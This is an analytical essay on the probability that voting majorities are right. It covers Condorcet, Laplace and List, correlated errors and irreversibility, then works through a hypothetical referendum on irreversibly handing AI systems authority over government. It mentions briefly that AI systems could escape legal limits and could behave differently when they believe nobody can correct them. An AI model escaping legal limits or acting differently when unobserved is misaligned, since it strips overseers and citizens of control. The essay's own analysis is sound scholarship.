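Condorcet looked for a risk so small that anyone would take it without hesitation. His first choice, according to *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (Daston, 2007), was the danger of crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather, on a sound boat with a competent crew. He had no reliable statistics for the crossing, so he used mortality tables instead. He took the difference between the risks of dying within a week at two neighbouring ages, such as 39 and 40, and arrived at 1 in 144,768 as the acceptable risk of a false conviction.

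If this is the permitted chance of error after a vote, the odds that the majority is right must be at least 144,767 to 1. With an even prior, independent voters with a competence of 0.9 need a margin of 6 to reach those odds. Voters with a competence of 0.7 need a margin of 15, and those with a competence of 0.51 need 298. Daston describes the permitted chance of error as a guarantee to every citizen. Applying it to each conviction is stricter, because most citizens never stand trial. Condorcet also assumed that people treat equally small risks alike, but Daston points out that research on how people choose between flying and driving contradicts this.

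Laplace thought a court should convict when the harm of a wrongful conviction, multiplied by its probability, is less than the danger of leaving a crime unpunished, including the danger that an acquittal would embolden others to commit crimes. He measured that danger by multiplying the probability of the offence by its gravity, so his rule is the same inequality as above. It follows that a death sentence requires stronger proof than a few months' detention, and that courts will acquit many guilty people if a minor offence carries a harsh penalty.

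In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace writes that the strongest argument of those who want to abolish the death penalty is that judicial errors cannot be repaired. In the French jury debate of 1835, a speaker quoted by the philosopher Ian Hacking used Laplace's figure for an 8 to 4 vote to claim that one in eight of the people executed was innocent. Others in the chamber loudly denied it.

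Laplace did not think anyone could calculate the threshold itself, because the danger from unpunished crime changes with the state of society. He proposed instead to limit the chance of error to 1 in 1,024, which his formula gives for nine unanimous jurors. A jury of twelve would have to be unanimous, since a single dissent raises the chance of error to 1 in 585. A court of 100 would need a vote of 66 to 34, and a million voters would need about 50.2 per cent. In large groups, the required margin is about 3.1 times the square root of the number of votes.

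In the *Essay*, however, he requires only nine votes out of twelve, with a chance of error of about 1 in 22. His two limits on the chance of error differ by a factor of nearly 50. He admits that the choice of a limit is where "the arbitrariness begins".

### From a threshold to a margin

When Condorcet's assumptions hold and competence is known, one can solve the formula for the posterior to find the margin that reaches a given threshold. List proves the result, which in terms of odds is

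m ≥ log[c/(1 − c) × (1 − r)/r] ÷ log[p/(1 − p)]

where r is the prior probability of the answer in favour of acting. The numerator combines how sure one needs to be with how improbable the answer was at the start, and the denominator is the weight of one vote. List's table of required margins includes these values:

| Competence | Threshold | Prior 0.001 | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
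| 0.51 | 0.99 | 288 | 230 | 115 | 88 |
| 0.51 | 0.999 | 346 | 288 | 173 | 146 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 29 | 23 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.999 | 35 | 29 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.999 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

List's main example has a defendant whose prior probability of guilt is 0.001, jurors with a competence of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.99. The required margin is 29 votes. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, but a jury of 600 would need only 315 guilty votes, or 52.5 per cent.

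Under these assumptions, even an enormous loss raises the required margin only slightly. Each time the loss grows tenfold relative to the gain, the margin must increase by about 6 votes at a competence of 0.6 and 58 at a competence of 0.51. Both numbers are tiny in an electorate of millions, so if the assumptions held, almost any referendum result would justify almost any action, however terrible a mistake would be.

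### The case against a fixed share

Constitutions and jury rules usually define a special majority, one that must exceed half the votes, as a share of the total. Rousseau thought the required share should approach unanimity as decisions become more serious. For example, he gave three quarters for legislation, two thirds for matters of state and a bare plurality for elections.

List argues that a fixed share of the vote has no epistemic basis in Condorcet's model, meaning that it doesn't correspond to any fixed probability of being right. Two thirds of twelve jurors is a margin of 4, which gives a posterior of 0.835 at a competence of 0.6 and an even prior. Two thirds of a thousand jurors is a margin of 334, which makes the chance of error negligible. With more than 17,300 voters, every margin in the table is equivalent to a share below 51 per cent.

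A required share can also prevent a large group from acting. If competence is 0.6, a thousand independent jurors will cast about 600 votes for the right answer, and their chance of reaching the 667 needed for two thirds is less than 1 in 100,000. Adding jurors makes them even more likely to fail to convict a guilty defendant. A required margin avoids this problem because, at any competence above one half, the expected margin grows with the number of voters and eventually exceeds any fixed requirement.

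The US Constitution requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, uses this rule to show how the meaning of a fixed share changes as a group grows. With thirteen states, the smallest sufficient majority was ten to three, a margin of 7. With fifty, it is 38 to 12, a margin of 26. (List gives the original margin as 5, from a vote of nine to four, but nine is less than three quarters of thirteen.) If each state judged independently with a competence of 0.7, the votes of the smallest sufficient majority would have multiplied the odds in favour of an amendment by 377 when there were thirteen states. They would now multiply the odds by nearly 4 billion, although nobody decided that amendments needed so much more certainty.

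### When a required share makes sense

The same paper asks what would have to be true for the share alone to determine the posterior. If voters judge independently and recognise both answers equally well, competence must fall as the group grows, in exactly this way:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−k/n))

The weight of each vote, log(p/(1 − p)), is then k/n. A margin of m votes has a total weight of km/n, which for a given k depends only on the majority's share of the vote. If k is 10, competence is 0.70 in a jury of 12, 0.60 in a jury of 24 and 0.52 in a jury of 100. Given an even prior, a two-thirds majority is right with probability 0.966 in all three.

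List suggests that competence might fall because jurors make less effort when each vote matters less, but finds no reason to expect this precise formula. If the formula did hold, the jury theorem would fail, and the chance of a two-thirds majority for the right answer would shrink towards zero as the jury grew.

Correlated votes provide a better reason. With the common-shock formula, in which the likelihood ratio is s/(1 − s) raised to the power K, the required share for a large electorate is the one that satisfies

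s/(1 − s) = [c/(1 − c) × (1 − r)/r]^(1/K)

For a competence of 0.6 and an even prior, this gives:

| Correlation | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.3% | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| 0.01 | 52.8% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| 0.1 | 77.2% | 92.8% | 97.9% |

These shares don't depend on the number of voters, so Rousseau's advice to require larger shares for more serious decisions is sound here. But no single share is right for every electorate, because a two-thirds rule is stricter than necessary at a correlation of 0.01 and much too lax at 0.1.

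The higher requirements are also rarely met. When yes is right, a large electorate with a correlation of 0.01 reaches the required 55.8 per cent about four times in five, but one with a correlation of 0.1 reaches the required 92.8 per cent fewer than once in 200 votes. A 92.8 per cent requirement would therefore block nearly all good actions along with the bad ones. The shares in the last row also depend on the extreme ends of the beta distribution, where a shared failure could easily explain the agreement.

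When voters recognise one answer more reliably than the other, the required majority is neither a fixed share nor a fixed margin. The earlier voters are right with probability 0.8 when the answer is yes and 0.6 when it is no, and their break-even share is 61.3 per cent. With an even prior and a threshold of 0.99, yes votes must exceed 61.3 per cent of the votes cast by at least 2.6 votes, which means 12 out of 14, or 616 out of 1,000. In a large electorate, the requirement is effectively 61 per cent.

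Protecting minorities and making the decision legitimate can also justify requiring a certain share of the vote, especially, as List observes, where there may be no independently correct answer. But requiring 67 per cent for those reasons does not by itself establish that the majority has at least a 0.99 probability of being right.

### Caution in the vote or in the rule

Angere and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a jury should never need more than a simple majority. They simulated a million juries of each size, whose members exchanged reasons for and against guilt over fifteen rounds and then voted. With the values given earlier and four in five defendants guilty, a perfect jury would score 2.4 on average. Large juries deciding by simple majority came close, while those that needed 70 per cent levelled off at about 2.0. The ranking stayed the same when all the defendants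 were innocent.

In this model, however, each juror votes guilty only if they think the probability of guilt is above 90 per cent. The votes already include this caution, so requiring a special majority adds it a second time. For example, the impressions of guilt of the jurors described earlier vary around 0 for innocent defendants and 1 for guilty ones. A 7 to 5 vote for guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by about 5 if these jurors vote guilty whenever their impression is above 0.5, but by about 50 if they do so only above 0.8.

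The simulations also count a missed quota as no verdict, give it a value of zero, and have the jury try again. In a referendum on a new action, a missed quota usually means that the action doesn't happen, which is the right outcome if yes is wrong. The result therefore can't be applied to voters who vote yes whenever they think yes is slightly more likely to be right than no, and with such voters the caution has to come from the voting rule.

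### What irreversibility adds

So far, irreversibility has counted only as one more reason a loss can be large. It also matters when more evidence will arrive later, because someone who waits can use that evidence to decide whether to act. Acting irreversibly now removes that option. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry made it independently the same year. The point holds even for people who have no special dislike of risk.

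A simple version shows how much it can raise the threshold. Suppose that a year's delay costs a fraction d of the gain. If the majority is wrong, there is a probability δ that the mistake comes to light during the year, and if it is right, nothing will suggest otherwise. With probability P the majority is right, and waiting sacrifices d × gain. With probability (1 − P)δ, waiting prevents the loss. When δ is larger than d, it is therefore better to act at once only if

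posterior odds > (loss/gain) × (δ/d)

If a wrong choice loses nine times what a right one gains, the probability of being right must ordinarily exceed 0.9 to justify acting. If waiting would lose 2 per cent of the gain but have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a mistake, the odds required to act immediately rise from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1, a probability of 0.989. Among independent voters with a competence of 0.6 and an even prior, the required margin rises from 6 votes to 12. In a large electorate with the same competence and a correlation of 0.1, the required share of the vote rises from 77 to 92 per cent.

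If the action were reversible, one could take it now and undo it when the mistake appeared, avoiding most of the loss. Waiting loses its advantage if it is also irreversible, as when a patient will die without treatment, because d is then close to 1. Waiting is also pointless if nobody expects to learn anything from it. The higher threshold applies only to acting now, so a posterior of 0.95 in the example is a reason to wait and look for errors rather than abandon the proposal.

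Laplace describes courts that used delay in this way. When the evidence against an accused person was very strong but not enough to convict, they detained him for a time in the hope of learning more. He adds that countries that prized individual liberty rejected the practice as arbitrary and open to abuse. The delay harmed the accused, who might be innocent.

### A second vote

The group can use the extra time to vote again. If all the votes were independent and equally likely to be right, the group could add the two margins together. But the same voters, with the same information, will probably make the same mistakes.

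Suppose that an electorate is so large that only a shared error can make the majority wrong, and that there is a probability w of such an error on any one occasion. Let λ be the probability that the influences behind the first result also decide the second. Otherwise the second vote is a fresh trial with the same chance of error. If both votes favour the same answer,

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − w)/w × [1 − (1 − λ)w] ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)w]

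The first fraction is the effect of the first vote, and the rest is what the second adds. With an even prior and w at 0.05, one vote gives a probability of 0.95. A second vote for the same answer raises it as follows:

| Probability that the same influences decide both votes | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 |
| 0.9 | 0.954 |
| 1 | 0.950 |

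To reach a threshold of 0.99, λ must be below about 0.14. A repeat of the vote a month later, after the same campaign, is unlikely to meet that condition. A repeat after several years, with new evidence and different people making the arguments, might come closer.

If the second vote favours the other side, the two results cancel and the posterior returns to the prior, whatever the value of λ or the size of either majority. A second vote can therefore also expose a mistake. With λ at one half, it reverses a wrong result 47.5 per cent of the time and a right one 2.5 per cent.

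An old French rule shows a bad way to combine two votes. When a jury convicted by seven votes to five, five judges also voted, and the law added their votes to the jurors'. If three judges favoured acquittal and two favoured conviction, the total was nine to eight and the conviction stood. Laplace objected in 1816 that the second vote counted as confirming the conviction even though it had reduced an already insufficient majority. By his formula, the chance of error rises from 0.29 after the jury's vote to 0.41 after the combined vote. He proposed that the judges' majority should prevail whenever it sided with the jury's minority.

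### When no margin is enough

A group may be too small to reach the required margin. In List's example, which requires a margin of 29, even a unanimous jury of twelve would raise the probability of guilt from 0.001 to only about 0.115, so it could never justify a conviction. More jurors would solve this problem if they judged independently.

More voters can't help when the obstacle is a shared error. With an even prior, a chance w that the electorate is misled limits the posterior to 1 − w, so no majority can reach the threshold unless w is smaller than the tolerable chance of error. Laplace's limit would require the electorate to be misled less than once in 1,024 votes, and Condorcet's less than once in 144,768. No electorate has a long enough record to support either figure. By the earlier calculation from past votes, the first would take 1,022 comparable votes without a mistake, and the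 second 144,766.

A failure common to the voters can make a threshold unreachable at any vote share. In the earlier example, where a failure has probability 0.1 and produces yes votes of around 90 per cent, the probability that yes is right peaks at about 0.992, at a yes share of 65 per cent. If the choice requires 0.999, even that share is not enough, because a smaller one is weaker evidence that yes is right and a larger one is more likely to result from the failure.

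Evidence from outside the vote can make up the difference. If w is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.99, the most decisive vote multiplies the odds by 19. The odds need to reach 99 to 1, so other evidence must already make the answer about 84 per cent probable. The alternative is to take a smaller or partly reversible action. If its loss is only 18 times its gain, the threshold is 0.947, which this electorate can reach from an even prior.

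## A vote on an irreversible AI question, worked through

Suppose that 100 million people vote on whether to give AI systems final authority over public spending and the courts, with no way to take it back. If no wins, nothing changes and the country can vote again later. Supporters predict that the systems would keep acting in people's interests after nobody could correct them. For the calculations below, yes is right if that prediction is true, and no is right if it is false. The truth might take decades to emerge, but it does not depend on how many people believe the prediction, so the tally can be evidence about it.

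### Prediction and preference on one ballot

Voters would also be expressing a preference. Someone who expects the systems to govern well may still vote no because she thinks people should govern themselves, so her vote is not evidence that the systems would govern badly.

The web page *Should we build ASI* describes a vote that concerns only preferences. Experts know how to build artificial superintelligence, and they are confident that it would have a 90 per cent chance of leading to utopia and a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. They will build it only if most of the world votes yes. By the usual rule for decision thresholds, a voter should vote yes if she thinks extinction is less than nine times as bad as utopia is good. A 90 to 10 result in favour would show that most people think so, but it would not change the chance of extinction, because the page stipulates the probabilities.

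The imaginary ballot mixes predictions with preferences. Suppose 40 per cent of the electorate votes purely on preference and yes wins by 51 to 49. If the preference voters divide evenly, the remaining 60 per cent splits 31 to 29 in favour of the prediction. If they divide 25 to 15 for yes, the rest splits 26 to 34, so most people who judged the prediction rejected it. The published result is the same in both cases. Asking separately "Do you expect this to work as promised?" and "If it did, would you want it?" would help distinguish them, although people's wishes probably influence what they expect.

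### Three results under different assumptions

To favor the tally, we assume that everyone votes on the prediction and that the prediction had a 50% chance of being true before the vote. The table shows the probability that yes is right after yes wins by each margin. The rows with a correlation use the common-shock formula with an average competence of 0.6.

| Assumptions | 51–49 | 60–40 | 90–10 |
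|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| Independent, 5% chance that voters are misled | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correlation 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.9997 | over 0.9999 |
| Correlation 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.9998 |
| Correlation 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Correlation 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Correlation 0.05, 5% chance that voters are misled | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
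| Correlation 0.05, 20% chance that voters are misled | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Correlation 0.05, voters lean towards yes | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.999 |
| Correlation 0.05, voters lean towards no | 0.86 | 0.96 | over 0.9999 |

The first two rows require only that competence is above one half except when voters are misled. In the last two rows, the leaning is ten percentage points. Without a leaning, an average of 60 per cent of voters vote yes if yes is right and 40 per cent if yes is wrong. A leaning towards yes raises these averages to 70 and 50 per cent, and a leaning towards no lowers them to 50 and 30 per cent. In the common-shock model, a leaning of this size towards yes divides the odds by about 5.2 whatever the result of the vote, and raises the break-even share to 61 per cent.

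The rows that assume independent voters are not believable for a mass vote. If independent voters had the same ten-point leaning towards yes, their break-even share would be 60.3 per cent. A 60 per cent result would then be overwhelming evidence for no, and a 61 per cent result overwhelming evidence for yes. Nobody knows an electorate's leanings well enough to draw such conclusions from a difference of one point.

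A correlation of 0.05 means that the share of voters who are right typically varies by about 11 points from one question to another. At that correlation, a 51 per cent vote is nearly worthless as evidence, because it raises an even chance only to 0.54, and even a small leaning matters more than the result. At 60 per cent, the probability that the majority is right depends heavily on which row is correct, ranging from 0.47 to near certainty.

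In several rows, the near-certain figures for a 90 per cent vote depend on the extreme end of the beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.05 and no leaning, an electorate would give the right answer such a large majority in fewer than one in 2,000 votes. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a common failure, such as a very effective campaign, that produces an average yes vote of 90 per cent whichever answer is right. The probability that yes is right after a 90 to 10 vote then falls from 0.9998 to 0.59, while the figures for 51 and 60 per cent hardly change.

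### Adding a prior and a threshold

A more cautious observer might assume a correlation of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance that the voters are misled. Yes votes of 51, 60 and 90 per cent would then multiply the odds that yes is right by about 1.15, 3.8 and 19. If the prediction had a prior probability of 0.1, its posteriors would be 0.11, 0.30 and 0.68. With a prior of 0.9, they would be 0.91, 0.97 and 0.994.

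We can also run the calculation in reverse to find how high the prediction's prior probability must be for the vote to raise it above a decision threshold.

| Result | Prior needed for 0.9 | Prior needed for 0.99 | Prior needed for 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 0.89 | 0.989 | 0.9989 |
| 60–40 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 90–10 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A 51 per cent vote could therefore persuade only someone who was almost ready to act without it. Someone who started at even odds would need a 68 per cent vote to reach 0.9, and no vote could bring them to 0.99. A threshold of 0.9 seems too low for this ballot, since it allows a one in ten chance of a permanent mistake about who governs. At stricter thresholds, most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as long trials in which people could still withdraw the authority.

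If the voters could not be misled, and a correlation of 0.05 were the only complication, majorities of 64, 77 and 86 per cent would be enough from an even prior. Those requirements are demanding, but a 5 per cent chance of being misled makes them impossible to meet.

### Forecasts about AI as evidence of competence

No electorate has voted on a question like this and later learned the answer, so the nearest available record is of forecasts about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: developments they expected within six months usually took six to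 18 months.

The errors were often large. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

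Another measure is the length of software task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Todd reports that AI reached three hours in April.

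The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a less pessimistic forecast, in which the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

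A median forecast can be turned into a vote. Since most panellists expected a FrontierMath score below 32 per cent, most would have voted no if asked whether the score would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2026. They would have been wrong by a wide margin, and adding more panellists like them would have made a wrong majority more likely.

These mistakes are all in the same direction and partly share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would continue, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. The pattern also appeared before the period he scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both groups underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

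Disagreement among forecasters also doesn't make their errors independent. Murphy and colleagues find that differences between experts account for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Forecasters can disagree widely and still nearly all err in the same direction. Anyone who took the spread of opinion as a sign of independent judgment would have been badly overconfident about the average forecast.

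There were exceptions. Most forecasters expected no large effects on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. His forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. By the end of 2025 he had corrected the mistakes he identified, and his later forecasts were more accurate. This kind of shared error can therefore shrink once people see the outcomes, but voters can't go back and correct an irreversible decision.

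An estimate of w, the chance that an electorate is misled, taken directly from this record depends on how the forecasts are counted. One count uses six of Todd's comparisons in which the usual forecast was too low (the two tests, the length of software tasks, the mathematics problem, company revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI) and the two correct forecasts, about output and employment. If every success rate was equally probable beforehand, two successes in eight give the next majority a 0.3 probability of being right. But if the six errors have one cause and count as one failure, and the two correct forecasts count as one success, the probability is 0.5.

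Neither figure is reliable. Todd chose the comparisons, and he is assessing a debate in which he had argued for fast progress. Any numerical error can also count as a wrong vote if one places the cut-off between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasting that AI would be used for 4 per cent of work tasks, when the answer was 5.7 per cent, is a much smaller mistake than being 28 years out on mathematics, yet each counts as one failure. Still, the record shows that majorities of informed people can all be wrong about AI in the same direction, so a w of 0.05 may well be too low.

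It is harder to say which way underestimating AI's capabilities would push the imaginary vote. People who make this error may vote no because they doubt that the systems could run public finances well, or yes because they underestimate the systems' ability to escape legal limits.

The ballot question is also conditional. It concerns what would happen if people gave up control, whereas most of the scored forecasts concern what will happen by a certain date. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but it lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are difficult to score because only one of the two paths ever happens, and after an irreversible step nobody can go back and try the other.

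### How opinion about AI divides

Polls cannot measure competence, because they do not compare answers with the truth, but they show how much the size of a majority depends on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all based on random samples. The table shows the AP-NORC result with two of Roser's.

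| Poll in 2026 | Larger side | Smaller side | Neither | Larger side's share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 64%, AI is developing too fast | 8%, too slowly | 28% | 89% |
| Pew | 52%, more concerned than excited | 9%, more excited than concerned | 39% | 85% |
| Quinnipiac | 55%, AI will do more harm | 34%, more good | 11% | 62% |

The public is critical in all three polls, but the last column ranges from 62 to 89 per cent. If these were votes on a matter of fact, with a correlation of 0.05, an even prior and no other complications, the majority would be right with probability 0.86 in the Quinnipiac poll and over 0.999 in the AP-NORC poll. The questions differ, so some of the gap reflects real differences in opinion. But Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37 per cent did in the Pew poll.

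In the AP-NORC sample, 27 per cent thought AI was developing at about the right pace (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A two-option ballot would force them to choose or abstain. The vote that AI is developing too fast would be 89 to 11 if they all abstained, and about 65 to 35 if they all voted no. The same formula would give a probability of over 0.999 that the majority is right in the first case and 0.91 in the second, even though nobody had changed their mind.

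Wording also affects how far the parties differ. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. On Pew's question about concern and excitement, the gap was seven points (56 and 49 per cent). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked how serious the risks were, and 53 per cent of Democrats but 29 per cent of Republicans answered "very serious". Divisions of this size suggest that party loyalty, or something related to it, influences many answers at once. Opposing loyalties can partly cancel in a national total, but they might not if both parties' leaders backed the same side.

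Opinion can also move as a whole. Among people who chose between concerned and excited, the concerned share rose from about 67 per cent in 2021, when Pew first asked its question in slightly different words, to about 85 per cent in 2026. Part of this change is presumably a reasonable response to events, so it does not measure shared error. But a shift of 18 points in under five years makes it hard to defend a correlation as low as 0.01, at which shared influences would typically move the share of right votes by only about five points.

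The shift matters for preferences as well. A 51 per cent vote would show what most voters wanted on one day, and that majority would disappear if one voter in a hundred changed sides. This weakness is tolerable when a decision is reversible, because people can vote again if opinion changes. The transfer of authority would be irreversible, so it would bind its supporters to a preference they might no longer hold. It would also bind the 49 million who never held that preference and everyone too young to vote.

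A yes majority would be surprising at present. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 Americans consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If voters voted yes while still reluctant, the evidence would have had to overcome their caution, as in the row for voters who lean towards no, where even a 51 per cent vote gives a probability of 0.86. But an effective campaign could also have removed their caution without making the prediction any more likely to be true, so an observer would need to know what had changed people's minds.

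AI systems could themselves become a source that many voters share. Labow reports that 21 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot in the 2026 midterm elections, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. In the opinion-leader model, if one voter in ten copies the same source, that source decides the result when the voters' own competence is 0.55 or a little lower. People consult different systems and need not follow the advice, but Kohli's panel of nine models suggests that systems from different companies often make the same mistakes. A vote on whether to trust AI with authority could then depend partly on errors that AI systems share.

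### Proposals that require public support

Some published proposals make public support a condition for building superintelligence. The best known is a statement launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. The statement, reproduced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. The statement does not define "strong" as a share of the vote, a margin or a poll result.

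*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by many organisations and public figures, repeats both conditions. It adds that decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life "require democratic support", again without specifying how much. Another clause forbids AI development that would irreversibly limit people's agency over their future. Read literally, this rules out the transfer of authority on the imaginary ballot even if everyone voted yes. The petition *We Did Not Consent* asks for "referendum-style processes" on whether and how to pursue artificial general intelligence, but also doesn't specify the required majority.

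One sensible reading of the two conditions is that scientists would judge whether the technology is safe, and the public would decide whether it wants the technology. Public support would then be a matter of consent, and how much is needed would depend on views about legitimacy rather than on the probability that the majority is right. This section's arithmetic would apply mainly to the scientific consensus. Scientists know more than most voters, but they read the same papers and rely on the same tests as one another. The median answer of 2054 came from researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

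For such a condition to treat public support as evidence of safety as well, it would have to state the share of support required, and that share would depend on numbers nobody has measured. Under the more cautious observer's assumptions, 68 per cent would be enough for a threshold of 0.9, but no share would be enough for 0.99.

They would also have to say how to count the answers, because the same poll can yield a majority of 64 or 95 per cent. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone who did not choose the 5 per cent option.

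*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to help set the pace of development. Using an assembly instead of a much larger electorate would lose much less information than the difference in size suggests. With a correlation of 0.05 between votes, 500 members are equivalent to about 19 independent voters, and 100 million voters are equivalent to 20. Unlike most voters, the members could spend weeks hearing evidence and questioning experts. This could raise their competence, but it could also raise the correlation between their votes if they all heard the same witnesses.

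Other proposals do not depend on public opinion. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes an outright prohibition, enforced by a new federal agency, with no provision for lifting it after a vote. The bill may well be popular, since Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent systems. But the prohibition would remain in force if that majority disappeared, unless Congress changed the law.

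### Which inputs change the answer most

One can compare the inputs by starting from the more cautious observer's assumptions and changing one at a time. This observer assumes an even prior, a competence of 0.6, a correlation of 0.05, a 5 per cent chance of being misled and no leaning. These values give a posterior of 0.53 after a 51 per cent vote, 0.79 after a 60 per cent vote and 0.95 after a 90 per cent vote.

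| Input and range | 51–49 | 60–40 | 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.11 to 0.91 | 0.30 to 0.97 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Leaning, from ten points towards yes to ten towards no | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.47 to 0.91 | 0.95 throughout |
| Correlation, from 0.3 to 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.54 to 0.95 | 0.71 to 0.95 |
| Competence, from 0.55 to 0.7 | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Chance of being misled, from 0.2 to 0 | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.9998 |
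| Number of voters, from 1,000 to 100 million | 0.53 throughout | 0.79 throughout | 0.95 throughout |

An observer would know only two inputs in the table exactly, the number of voters and the result. Above about a thousand, the number of voters makes no visible difference. The prior has the largest effect in nearly every case, and it has to come from evidence about the AI systems, such as tests of how they behave when they believe nobody can correct them.

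Correlation is the only other input that anyone has measured, and those measurements come from language puzzles and criminal juries. The polls make a very low correlation implausible for opinions about AI but do not give a figure. The competence of 0.6 and the chance of being misled are both guesses, although the forecasting record suggests the chance of being misled is not small. After the prior, the most important unknown for a narrow result is the leaning, and current polls suggest reluctance, at least in the United States. For a lopsided result, the most important unknown is whether something could have misled most of the electorate or made nearly everyone vote yes regardless of the truth.

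An organiser could replace some of these guesses with measurements before a vote. They could ask a few thousand voters a hundred yes-or-no questions about AI that events will settle within a year, then score the answers. The scores would give estimates of average competence, the correlation between errors and any leaning towards yes. As with past votes, the accuracy of these estimates would depend mainly on the number of questions. Even a hundred questions would leave doubt about the ballot question, because no question settled within a year can test how AI systems behave once their authority is permanent.
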